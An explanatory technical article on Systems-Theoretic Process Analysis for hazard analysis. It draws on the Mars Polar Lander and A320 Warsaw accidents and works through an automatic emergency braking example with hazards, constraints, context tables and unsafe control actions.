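# Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding hazardous control signals in autonomous systems

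## Safety as a control problem

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions, such as aircraft, chemical plants, medical pumps, and cars that brake or steer themselves. An analyst starts with unacceptable outcomes and works back to the commands that could cause them, then to the measurements those commands are based on. The analyst then describes in writing how each dangerous command could arise, and engineers turn these descriptions into design requirements and test cases. People who train autonomous systems in simulation can also use them to decide which signals to corrupt and which controllers should receive the corrupted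 signals.

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well, and losses follow when that control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a component breaks, but also because components that all meet their specifications combine to push the system past a limit. Older techniques mostly model an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Prevention in this model means breaking a link in the chain, with a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank.

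The case for the change depends on when an analyst may study the parts of a system separately and add up the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four conditions: the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops connect the parts, and their interactions can be examined two at a time. A machine's weight meets these conditions, but the safety of a machine full of software usually does not, because safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact. For example, each airline could plan a sensible schedule and the sky over a large airport would still be dangerous at busy times. A controller with authority over all the airlines' flights is therefore needed to keep the aircraft apart.

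Leveson and Thomas count interlocks, backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as forms of control. Because they use the term so broadly, the claim that losses follow from inadequate control is almost true by definition. They themselves describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, so its value depends on whether people who adopt those assumptions find dangers that others overlook.

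### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander lost radio contact as planned when it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and it was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives premature shutdown of the descent engines as the most probable cause. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software was meant to shut off the engines when that happened. Ground tests showed that the sensors also signalled touchdown when the legs unfolded, which would happen while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software treated two consecutive positive readings as a landing, and most of the false signals lasted long enough to qualify. Because it stored that result, it would have shut off the engines as soon as the touchdown logic switched on at 40 metres.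 The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that height and would have hit the surface at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

It is hard to identify a part that failed, since the sensors responded to a jolt and the engines to a command. The JPL Special Review Board traced the software's behaviour to a sentence in the system-level requirements that nobody carried over into the software requirements. It forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later raised to 40. Without that sentence, the programmers may have seen no need to clear the memory at 40 metres, and no test covered it. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors early, 100 times a second, to keep the load on the processor constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. Together, the omission and the early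 readings led the software to treat a harmless jolt as a landing.

The programmers had planned for a faulty sensor. At 40 metres, the software checked each sensor and ignored any that already signalled touchdown. Engineers tested this with a sensor stuck on, and it worked. But a sensor that had triggered when its leg unfolded and then recovered would pass the check, while its earlier touchdown reading stayed in memory.

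Leveson and Thomas use the lander as an example of an accident without a component failure, but the board could not confirm its explanation because the spacecraft sent no data during the descent, and it rated six other causes as plausible. The board also wrote that the software was "not properly implemented", which sounds like a component failure. Whether the software "worked as specified" depends on which specification is meant, since it arguably met the document the programmers received but violated the system requirement above it. STAMP gives a reason not to rely on the word "failure" either way, because the engines would have stopped at 40 metres under either description.

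The opposite error, blocking a control action when it is needed, has also killed people. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, fast and with a tailwind, and only its right landing gear touched down at first. The aircraft's systems kept the ground spoilers and thrust reversers locked until the left gear touched down too, 9 seconds and about 750 metres later according to the accident report hosted by the University of Bielefeld. This delayed the braking, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The lock exists because reversers that open in the air can bring an aircraft down.

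### Once round the loop

Both accidents fit the basic control loop in Thomas's *Introduction to STPA* (2020), which places a controller above a controlled process. The controller issues a control action, which is a command to a process or to a lower controller. An actuator, such as a valve or a brake, turns the command into a physical effect that changes the process. A sensor measures the change and returns the measurement to the controller as feedback, which is information about the controlled process. The feedback updates the process model, which is the controller's estimate of the process's state, and a control algorithm uses that model to select the next command.

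The process model deserves the most attention. It includes the current state, the ways the process can change state, and the relationships that must hold among its variables (Thomas, 2018). A controller has access to the process only through this model, so a faultless algorithm with a wrong model will produce wrong commands. On Mars Polar Lander, the control action was the engine shutdown, the feedback was the reading from the leg sensors, and the relevant part of the process model was a single stored value meaning "landed".

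The same control loop also describes human controllers. Leveson and Thomas report a case from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz in which the brake pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce this dip, so pilots waiting for it pressed the brakes harder and for longer. The remedy was to supply the missing feedback, because stronger pedals would have hidden the problem.

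The loop has to prevent losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, a destroyed vehicle or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. For the lander, the loss was the failed mission, and one could write the hazard as "the lander nears the surface faster than its legs can withstand". The analysis concentrates on hazards because designers can influence the lander's speed but cannot choose the rocks at the landing site.

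### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Fault tree analysis, developed in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, starts from one unwanted event and works down to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND and OR gates until the branches end in basic events, such as a switch that sticks. The probabilities of the basic events are then combined to calculate the probability of the top event. For independent events A and B, an AND gate gives P(A) × P(B) and an OR gate gives P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). The assumption of independence is often wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and the valves meant to clear the smoke had no power because the malfunction had also shut down the unit that supplied them. Software adds another difficulty,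 since a missing requirement has no failure rate to enter in the tree. A fault tree can still include such a cause. Before the lander reached Mars, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that, JPL reports, included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team with no concerns about that signal, but the description was wrong.

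Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from the parts to the whole. The analyst lists the components, writes down how each can fail (a sensor may stick on, stick off or drift) and traces the effects upward. This suits hardware that wears out and breaks, and it makes the analyst consider every part. Because the analyst usually takes failures one at a time, FMEA can miss combinations. A larger gap is that it can miss hazards involving parts that work correctly. The Mars Polar Lander software passed a test with a stuck sensor, which is the sort of test an analyst would derive from a failure mode table. But a healthy sensor's brief, expected response to the wrong event is not a failure mode in the ordinary sense, and an analyst would add it to the table only after learning about the jolt from another source.

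Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method and cite presentations at MIT workshops as evidence, so the claim needs support from independent measured comparisons.

### From the 2012 book to the four steps

Leveson had put forward STAMP in the early 2000s. The full account came in 2012, when Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, took up ideas that aerospace engineers had pioneered in the 1950s under the name System Safety and built a set of techniques on them, STPA included. The layout of the procedure took a little longer to settle. Slides by Thomas (2013) number only two steps, the search for unsafe control actions and the search for their causes, and treat everything before them as groundwork. The 2018 handbook promotes the groundwork and arrives at four:

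1. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, which means the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and its hazards.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. The analyst goes through the control actions and asks in what context each would lead to a hazard if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it, or applied it for too long or too short a time.
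4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue such an unsafe control action, or why a safe command might not take effect.

### Reinforcement learning and the simulated adversary

Reinforcement learning develops a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, instead of having a person write the control algorithm. At each moment t, the simulated world has a state, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The controller, called the agent, takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward, r(t). The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward thus serves much of the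 purpose that written requirements serve for ordinary software. If a dangerous situation never comes up in the simulation, the agent gets no practice in handling it.

An adversary is a search procedure or a second learned policy that chooses disturbances in simulation to cause a hazard. A disturbance is any unintended change to a signal or to the process, whether from noise, a fault or an attack. If the adversary is a learned policy, its designers reward it for causing the hazard. Small disturbances may be enough to cause one. Two false readings from one leg sensor, a hundredth of a second apart, would have crashed a simulated Mars Polar Lander running the real flight software. After the real lander was lost, a test engineer working on the 2001 lander found the flaw by accident with a similar false signal, when he pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut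 down prematurely. An adversary that can alter every signal at every moment has an enormous space to search, and many of the crashes it finds will involve disturbances that could never happen. STPA's loss scenarios provide a reasoned basis for deciding where it should search.

The example throughout is a car with automatic emergency braking approaching a stationary obstacle. A radar and a camera measure the gap, software decides whether to brake, and the brakes carry out the command. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A braking command that comes half a second late adds another 10 metres.

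## Losses, hazards and the control structure

An analyst begins STPA by deciding where the system ends. This boundary is a choice, and Leveson advises drawing it around the conditions that designers have some control over. For a chemical plant, a release of toxic gas belongs inside the boundary. The wind and any town that later grows up nearby belong outside it, just as the rocks at the landing site are outside the lander's boundary.

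The boundary affects which hazards the analyst will find. In Leveson's example, an automatic door taken alone is dangerous if it closes on someone. In a building, it is also dangerous if it stays shut during a fire, and on a train, if it opens between stations. An analyst who looked only at the door mechanism would have no reason to think of a moving train. In the braking example, the boundary encloses the car, including its sensors, software and brakes, and the driver, whom designers can influence through warnings and controls. The road surface, the obstacle and the car behind are outside it.

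Losses come from the stakeholders. The analyst asks who they are and what they value, then rewrites each value as a loss. Leveson and Thomas add that a loss should not mention a component or a cause, such as "brake failure" or "human error", and that the analyst should record any loss the stakeholders decide to exclude. The example has two:

- L-1: People inside or outside the car die or suffer injury.
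- L-2: The car, another vehicle or another object suffers damage.

It excludes customer satisfaction, which Thomas lists for cars and which would matter to a manufacturer whose cars brake for shadows.

### Wording hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas add two tests to the definition of a hazard. A hazard must describe the whole system, and it must be a state the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" fails the second test, because the only way to prevent it is to stop flying.

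Published analyses do not always pass. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, reproduce the hazards from an earlier expert analysis of automatic emergency braking, which they used as a baseline for testing ChatGPT. One of them reads "Sensor signal/monitoring inadequate, inaccurate, delay or missing". That is a possible cause of a hazard. A sensor signal can go missing in a parked car without endangering anyone, and a car with perfect sensors can still hit an obstacle if its software brakes too late. The wording also points the analyst towards the sensors before the search for causes has begun. A better hazard for the example is:

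- H-1: The car is closer to an obstacle ahead than the distance it needs to stop. [L-1, L-2]

The brackets list the losses the hazard can lead to. H-1 does not refer to a specific component, so a late command, a worn brake or a driver who has switched the system off can all lead to it. H-1 is also measurable, with a limit of 25 metres using the example's illustrative figures. In the worst case, the obstacle stays where it is and the driver has no room to steer around it.

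Another common mistake is to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, which is circular because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) lists an "unsafe headway distance" to the most important object ahead as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against this wording, yet one of their own sample hazards is a vehicle that does not keep a "safe distance". Their aircraft hazard is more precise because it refers to minimum separation standards, which specify a number, while the vehicle hazard leaves the analyst to supply one.

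The second hazard is a consequence of the braking system itself:

- H-2: The car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared in front of a following car although no obstacle ahead requires it. [L-1, L-2]

The car behind is outside the system, but Leveson allows a hazard to describe the system's relationship to something outside it, such as an aircraft flying too close to a mountain. The threshold is illustrative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops, the gap shrinks by 20 metres, so a car 15 metres behind would hit it.

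Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, since a longer list usually contains causes of hazards or unnecessary detail. Leveson acknowledges that no tool exists for finding hazards and that no set is right or wrong, so the stakeholders must agree on one. Some authorities choose the hazards themselves, as the US Department of Defense does, for example, when it requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four specified hazards.

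The analyst then inverts each hazard to obtain a safety constraint, a condition the system must keep. A constraint can also state what must happen once the hazard has occurred. The example has both kinds:

- SC-1: The car must stay at least its stopping distance from an obstacle ahead. [H-1]
- SC-2: The car must not brake harder than 3 metres per second squared in front of a following car unless an obstacle ahead requires it. [H-2]
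- SC-3: If the car comes closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, it must reduce the speed of any impact. [H-1]

SC-3 matters because late braking still helps. If full braking starts 15 metres from the obstacle instead of 25, the car hits it at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 15), or about 12.6 metres per second, compared with 20 without braking. None of the constraints specifies radar or any other solution, so the designers can choose one.

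SC-1 and SC-2 are consistent as written, but they conflict when the controller is unsure whether an obstacle is there. Braking early protects against H-1 but risks H-2, and waiting for better evidence does the reverse. Leveson finds a similar conflict in train doors, which must open for an evacuation between stations but must not open away from a platform. She recommends looking for such conflicts early, while designers still have choices.

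### Drawing the control structure

Step 2 identifies how the constraints will be enforced. The analyst chooses the boxes in the control diagram by asking what has to be controlled. Leveson and Thomas divide the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground into problems of deceleration, acceleration and steering, which lead to subsystems such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust. A car approaching an obstacle needs the same three kinds of control. The braking example covers only deceleration and assumes that the driver's foot is off the accelerator and the car stays in its lane. An analyst should write such assumptions next to the diagram.

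The control structure diagram models functions, so its boxes and arrows need not match the hardware. A command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but a first diagram needs only one arrow from the pilot to the aircraft. An arrow means only that the design provides a way to send the information, which may still arrive late, wrong or not at all.

The control structure is ordered vertically by authority, so a controller sits above whatever it commands. Control actions point down and feedback points up, while controllers at the same level can exchange other information sideways. Being able to trigger a response does not count as authority. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic controllers act, but they still manage the airspace. A collision warning may make a driver brake, but it is feedback because the driver decides how to respond.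 Leveson and Thomas think a mistake here usually does little damage, because an analyst who draws a command as feedback will skip it in step 3 but consider in step 4 what happens when it is missing or late.

The labels follow from each controller's responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, a brake control unit must pulse the brakes during a skid, which it can detect from wheel speeds. The arrow is therefore labeled "wheel speed" rather than "status", which is too vague, or "shared bus", which describes the wiring. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) checks the result with four conditions taken from the control theorist W. Ross Ashby. Every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. If the diagram shows no way for a controller to observe something it must react to, either the diagram or the design is incomplete.

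Analysts refine the diagram by dividing its boxes into smaller parts. Thomas does this in three stages for a self-driving test car. The first diagram shows the vehicle as one box, together with the safety drivers, route planners, engineers and managers who run the tests. The second divides the vehicle into the car, its sensors and Baidu's Apollo 2.0 driving software. The third divides the software into functions such as perception, prediction, planning and control, and shows the values they exchange, including a "desired trajectory". Each stage adds arrows to examine, though a single neural network that performed all these functions might have no such arrows inside it.

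### What happens to a missing signal

The diagram limits the rest of the analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), step 3 takes its control actions from the step 2 model, so the analyst never considers a command that has no arrow in the diagram. In the car that Gautham and colleagues analysed, the emergency braking system also sends a status value to a separate speed controller when it acts, and the speed controller uses it to decide whether to keep accelerating. One of the dangers they list is that the value changes before the speed controller has read it. An analyst who had drawn only the sensors, the brake controller and the brakes would have missed this danger.

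Leveson and Thomas accept incomplete diagrams more readily. They write that an analysis can start with one controller, one control action and one process, because later steps help to find missing feedback. This works when the design itself lacks the feedback. The analyst asks how the controller would learn its distance from the obstacle, finds no arrow for it in the diagram, and has found a flaw. It works less well when the real car has a signal that the diagram lacks, perhaps because a software update added it, since little in the later steps leads the analyst to ask about it. Anyone who then uses the diagram to choose which signals to disturb in simulation will miss that signal too.

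Merging boxes can also hide signals. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) drew an emergency braking system with its sensors and controller in one box, for brevity. Their diagram has no arrow for a radar reading, so an analyst cannot use it to tell a false reading from a software error. They brought the sensors back later by matching their hazard scenarios to a list of known attacks on radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). An analyst who wants to know which signals to disturb has good reason to draw the sensors from the start, although Leveson and Thomas also advise leaving them out at first.

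### Dividing automated driving by decision

A fully automated car makes many more decisions than a braking system, and the analyst has to choose how to divide them among boxes. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, propose a division for a highway pilot, a system that drives on highways while a person stays ready to take over. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the car industry's term for avoiding hazards that do not come from a malfunction.) They take three levels of decision from the driving automation standard SAE J3016:

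- The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip and can refuse to start or break the trip off.
- The tactical controller plans manoeuvres and gives the level below a trajectory.
- The operational controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow that trajectory.

This gives each controller a limited task. The strategic controller must not accept a destination unless it can guarantee reaching it safely. The operational controller must stay close enough to the trajectory, but the level above is responsible for the trajectory's safety. After a simulated crash, an analyst could ask separately whether the car should have been on that road, whether it chose a safe path and whether it followed the path.

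Emergency braking does not fit well into a strict division between tactical and operational control. SAE J3016 assigns the response to objects and events to both levels. If the levels were strictly divided, the operational controller would keep following an outdated trajectory towards an obstacle until the tactical controller replaced it. A separate brake controller could react sooner, but the brakes would then receive commands from two sources, and the analyst would have to consider what happens when those commands conflict. STPA permits either arrangement because arrows in the control structure may skip levels.

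Yang and colleagues also place the road and other traffic inside the controlled process, where some other analysts treat them as inputs to the controllers. They do this because a car affects the drivers around it through its movements, lights and horn. In the braking example, the analyst could then draw how the driver behind reacts to the brake lights. They also argue that a complete analysis becomes possible in theory if scenarios come from the control structure instead of a list prepared in advance. That could hold only if the structure contained every relevant path.

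The evidence for the proposal is thin. Yang and colleagues report 13 system-level hazards, more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and 24 control flows. Those control flows cover only the strategic and operational controllers, although Yang and colleagues call the tactical controller the most critical. They do not compare their structure with another one, so it is a plausible way to divide the work, but nobody has measured whether it is better.

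### The structure of the braking example

The braking example needs only a small control structure, with the driver at the top, the brake controller below, and then the brakes, which act on the car. A range sensor and a speed sensor supply feedback. The range sensor contains the radar, the camera and the software that combines their readings. The table lists its internal signals separately because a disturbance might affect only one of them. The design and its values are illustrative.

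| Signal | From | To | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off setting | Driver | Brake controller | Control action | Whether automatic braking may act |
| Pedal braking | Driver | Brakes | Control action | Deceleration the driver requests |
| Braking command | Brake controller | Brakes | Control action | Requested deceleration, 0 to 8 m/s² |
| Radar gap | Radar | Combining software | Feedback | Distance to the obstacle, in metres |
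| Camera gap | Camera | Combining software | Feedback | Distance to the obstacle, in metres |
| Measured gap | Range sensor | Brake controller | Feedback | Combined distance, in metres |
| Measured speed | Speed sensor | Brake controller | Feedback | Speed of the car, in m/s |
| Brake pressure | Brakes | Brake controller | Feedback | Whether the brakes have responded |
| Collision warning | Brake controller | Driver | Feedback | Alert that a collision is near |
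| System status | Brake controller | Driver | Feedback | On, off or faulty |
| Displayed speed | Speed sensor | Driver | Feedback | Speed of the car, in m/s |
| View of the road | Surroundings | Driver | Feedback | What the driver can see |

The table omits purely physical links, such as tyre friction and the radar echo. The driver and the brake controller can both command the brakes, and the example assumes the brakes follow whichever command calls for harder braking.

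This design does not fully meet Ashby's conditions. The brake controller receives the gap and the speed, which it needs to avoid H-1. To assess H-2 fully, it would also need data on whether a car is following and how closely, which it does not receive. The designers could add a rear sensor, or they could allow hard braking only when the measured gap requires it. The second option is cheaper, but it makes both hazards depend on the measured gap. If the reading is too long, the car may brake too late for a real obstacle. At 20 metres per second on an empty road, a false reading of 20 metres would make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

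## Finding unsafe control actions

In step 3, the analyst examines each command without considering the reason for it, such as a false reading of the gap. This produces a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs), whose causes the analyst looks for in step 4.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes:

- Not given: the system does not brake as the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing.
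- Given: the system brakes during a normal takeoff.
- Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the system starts braking too many seconds after touchdown.
- Given for the wrong length of time: the system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Duration matters only for commands that continue over time. If the aircraft had separate commands to start and stop braking, an analyst would record an early release as a "stop" command given too early, so the list would still cover the danger. For commands with a size or direction, analysts also need to check those values, because a system can brake at the right moment but too weakly, or brake harder on one side and turn the aircraft.

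Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The logic is easy to accept, since a controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives has content, a starting time and sometimes a duration. However, Thomas notes in the doctoral thesis *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013) that early applications of STPA left out "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after a more systematic search found UCAs that nobody had found before. Even with a complete set of types, an analyst can miss UCAs, because they still have to think of the circumstances in which each type would be hazardous.

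### Why a UCA needs a context

A well-formed UCA has five parts. In "The brake controller does not give the braking command while the car is approaching a close obstacle [H-1]", the source is the brake controller, the type is "does not give", and the control action is the braking command. The context is everything from "while" to "obstacle", and "[H-1]" links the UCA to a hazard.

A UCA is useless unless it states the context in which the control action is unsafe. "The brake controller gives the braking command", for example, describes normal operation. Step 3 also requires the analyst to invert each UCA into a constraint on the controller, and this one would become "the brake controller must not give the braking command", which would prohibit automatic braking. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would not have included a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

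A vague context gives engineers little to design for. One example in Thomas's thesis is a space station's robotic arm that captures an arriving spacecraft "too early". Engineers can design for the more precise version, in which the arm captures the spacecraft while its thrusters are still on.

The context must describe the true state of the world. "The brake controller brakes while it wrongly believes an obstacle is ahead" already includes a cause, the wrong belief, which gives an analyst no reason to look for other causes of braking on an empty road, such as a coding error. Leveson and Thomas also warn against replacing the context with the outcome, as in "brakes, resulting in a collision", because this gives engineers no condition to design for. STPA is a worst-case method, so a missing brake command stays on the list of UCAs even if a safeguard exists, such as a driver who might brake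 in time.

Thomas (2025) still teaches this format in *Developing STPA Scenarios* and cites a request to make step 4 more like it because the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc".

### Listing the contexts

The format includes the context but provides no method for finding it. Thomas's thesis provides a method called the context table. The analyst picks a controller and one of its commands, then uses the hazards to identify the conditions that determine whether the command is safe. These conditions become variables in the controller's process model. The analyst lists the possible values of each variable, writes every combination as a row, and marks in each row whether giving the command is hazardous and whether withholding it is. Two more columns cover giving the command too early and too late.

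For a train's door controller, the hazards are doors that close on a person, doors that open while the train is moving or away from a station, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. The analyst derives four variables from these hazards: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. When the train is stopped in an emergency, passengers need the doors to open, so the analyst marks the open command as safe in that context, but giving it too late or not at all is hazardous.

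The values listed for each variable must cover every possibility. For a door, they must include "partly open" as well as "open" and "closed". In large systems, the variables also come in layers. In a proton therapy machine, which treats tumours with a beam, the top-level variable is the area the beam will hit. That area depends partly on the patient's position, which depends on where the treatment table is and how the patient lies on it. An analyst can fill in a table of values for the top layer first and add the lower layers later.

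The table also makes Ashby's conditions more specific, because the controller's process model must contain at least the variables that appear in its hazardous contexts.

Thomas expresses the table in logic so that software can process it. In simplified form, for one controller and one command:

- HP(c) is true if giving the command in context c leads to a hazard.
- HNP(c) is true if withholding the command in context c leads to a hazard.
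- R(c) is true if the controller is required to give the command in context c.

A safe set of requirements must satisfy two conditions for every c:

HP(c) ⇒ ¬R(c)

HNP(c) ⇒ R(c)

Here ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A program can compute R from HP and HNP. If both are true for the same context, no R satisfies the two conditions, and the program can report that the design gives the controller no safe choice. Engineers normally have to decide the values of HP and HNP themselves, because a complete and accurate model of the system rarely exists early in a project. They start with a list of every combination and strike out the harmless rows.

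A case study in the thesis found such conflicts in the design of a nuclear power plant. It examines a valve on the pipe that carries steam away from a steam generator, where water takes up heat from the reactor's coolant. Closing the valve contains a leak but also cuts off one of the routes by which heat leaves the reactor. The table has 16 contexts, formed from four yes-or-no variables: whether a tube in the generator has ruptured, whether the generator's water supply pipe is leaking, whether the steam pipe is leaking, and whether other systems provide enough cooling. Closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous in the seven contexts that combine at least one rupture or leak with too little other cooling.

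After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reports that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven contexts for this valve. Existing valve controllers do not take the other cooling systems into account and may close the valve after any rupture. Thomas provisionally chose to leave it open if a ruptured tube was the only damage, accepting contamination to maintain cooling, and left the final decision to specialists. The finding is tentative, but a full enumeration should reveal gaps like this, because people who think up contexts one at a time tend to consider only single failures.

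### The size of the braking table

The weakness of enumeration is the size of the table it produces. If the variables have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ possible values, the table has k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ rows. For each row, the analyst must make four judgements about whether it is hazardous to give the command, give it too early, give it too late or withhold it.

Suppose the analyst in the braking example divides the car's speed into 5 bands, the gap to the obstacle into 10 and the road's grip into 3, and also records whether another car is following and whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. (All values in the example are illustrative.) The table then has 5 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 600 contexts, and the analyst must make four judgements for each, or 2,400 in total. Each additional yes-or-no variable would double the number of contexts and judgements.

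Most of these distinctions have no bearing on the hazards. Thomas recommends dividing continuous variables only where a hazard depends on the division, and H-1 depends on how the gap compares with the stopping distance. Speed, gap and grip can therefore give way to two variables. The car is either moving or stopped, and the obstacle has four possible values:

- None: no obstacle is ahead.
- Far: the car can travel on for more than half a second before the gap shrinks to its stopping distance. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, this means a gap of more than 35 metres.
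- Close: the car has half a second or less, which means a gap of 25 to 35 metres.
- Too close: the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance of 25 metres.

The table now has 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 contexts and needs 128 judgements. Rules can fill in most of it. For the command "brake harder than 3 metres per second squared", one rule marks withholding the command as H-1 whenever the car is moving and the obstacle is close or too close. Another rule marks giving the command as H-2 whenever the car is moving, another car is following, and the obstacle is far or absent. The analyst should write rules for the safe rows as well, because a blank row could be one that is safe or one the analyst forgot. Thomas describes tools that apply such rules, report rules that contradict each other, and find rows that no rule covers. These tools have filled tables of several hundred rows from a few rules.

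Logical simplification then merges rows in which a variable makes no difference. It reduces the thesis's table for withholding the "open door" command from 16 rows to six. The braking table shrinks from 32 to four:

| Car | Obstacle | Following car | Contexts merged | Hard braking given | Hard braking withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Any | Yes or no | 16 | Safe | Safe |
| Moving | Close or too close | Yes or no | 8 | Safe | H-1 |
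| Moving | None or far | Yes | 4 | H-2 | Safe |
| Moving | None or far | No | 4 | Safe | Safe |

The table no longer includes the driver's brake pedal. The worst case is the same whether or not the driver is braking, because a driver who is braking may let go. The first row also assumes a level road and a car that does not creep forward when the brakes release.

Compressing the variables into the word "close" hides the state of the road. If the surface allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and an obstacle 60 metres away is already close. The brake controller would have to know the grip to recognise this, but no signal in the control structure carries that information. The four-row table doesn't show this gap, so to find it an analyst has to follow the variables down a layer, as with the proton beam.

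Braking and not braking are never both hazardous in the same row, so the example passes the check for conflicts. It passes only because H-2 excludes braking that an obstacle requires. If the car brakes fully for a real obstacle, a driver 15 metres behind will still hit the car. At 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop, so a controller that reliably detected the obstacle at that distance could stop the car in time without braking hard.

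### The unsafe control actions of the brake controller

The four rows show when the controller must brake and when it must not. For a full list, the analyst adds the strength, timing and duration of the command:

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not given | The brake controller does not give the braking command while the car is moving and an obstacle is close or too close. | H-1 |
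| UCA-2 | Given | The brake controller requests more than 3 m/s² while the car is moving, another car is following and no obstacle is ahead. | H-2 |
| UCA-3 | Given, too weak | The brake controller requests too little deceleration to stop within the gap while the car is moving and an obstacle is close. | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | Too early | The brake controller requests more than 3 m/s² while the car is moving, another car is following and the obstacle ahead is still far. | H-2 |
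| UCA-5 | Too late | The brake controller first gives the braking command when the car is moving and the obstacle is already too close. | H-1 |
| UCA-6 | Stopped too soon | The brake controller stops giving the braking command while the car is still moving and the obstacle is close or too close. | H-1 |
| UCA-7 | Applied too long | The brake controller keeps requesting more than 3 m/s² while the car is moving, another car is following and the obstacle has left the lane. | H-2 |

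In UCA-2, UCA-4 and UCA-7, braking is hazardous. These three conflict with the other four in the same way that SC-2 conflicts with SC-1.

Some of the other unsafe control actions require only a small error. To stop before an obstacle 35 metres away, the car must decelerate at 20² / (2 × 35), or about 5.7 metres per second squared, so a request for 3 is an instance of UCA-3 even though the car slows down. For UCA-6, suppose the car starts braking at full strength 25 metres from the obstacle and the controller releases the brakes at 5 metres per second. The car then covers the remaining distance, about 1.6 metres, in a third of a second.

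Order and direction do not apply here, because the controller sends a single value that can only slow the car. Excessive braking is harder to rule out because it puts the car behind at greater risk. With the obstacle at 35 metres, the controller might request 8 m/s² when 5.7 m/s² would be enough. H-2 does not cover this case, since the obstacle does require hard braking. Leveson and Thomas advise an analyst who finds a UCA that leads to no listed hazard to consider adding or rewording a hazard. This example leaves H-2 unchanged and accepts the extra braking as a margin against H-1, a decision the analyst should record.

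The table assumes that the driver has left automatic braking on. Switching it on or off is also a control action, and switching it off while the car is moving towards a close obstacle is a UCA with the driver as its source.

Each UCA yields a constraint. Thomas offers a template for each type, including a time limit for late commands, so UCA-5 could become "the brake controller must give the braking command within half a second after an obstacle becomes close". Inverting UCA-2 word for word would give a constraint that depends on a following car, which the controller cannot detect. The constraint in the example therefore forbids hard braking whenever no obstacle is ahead, which is stricter than necessary for safety.

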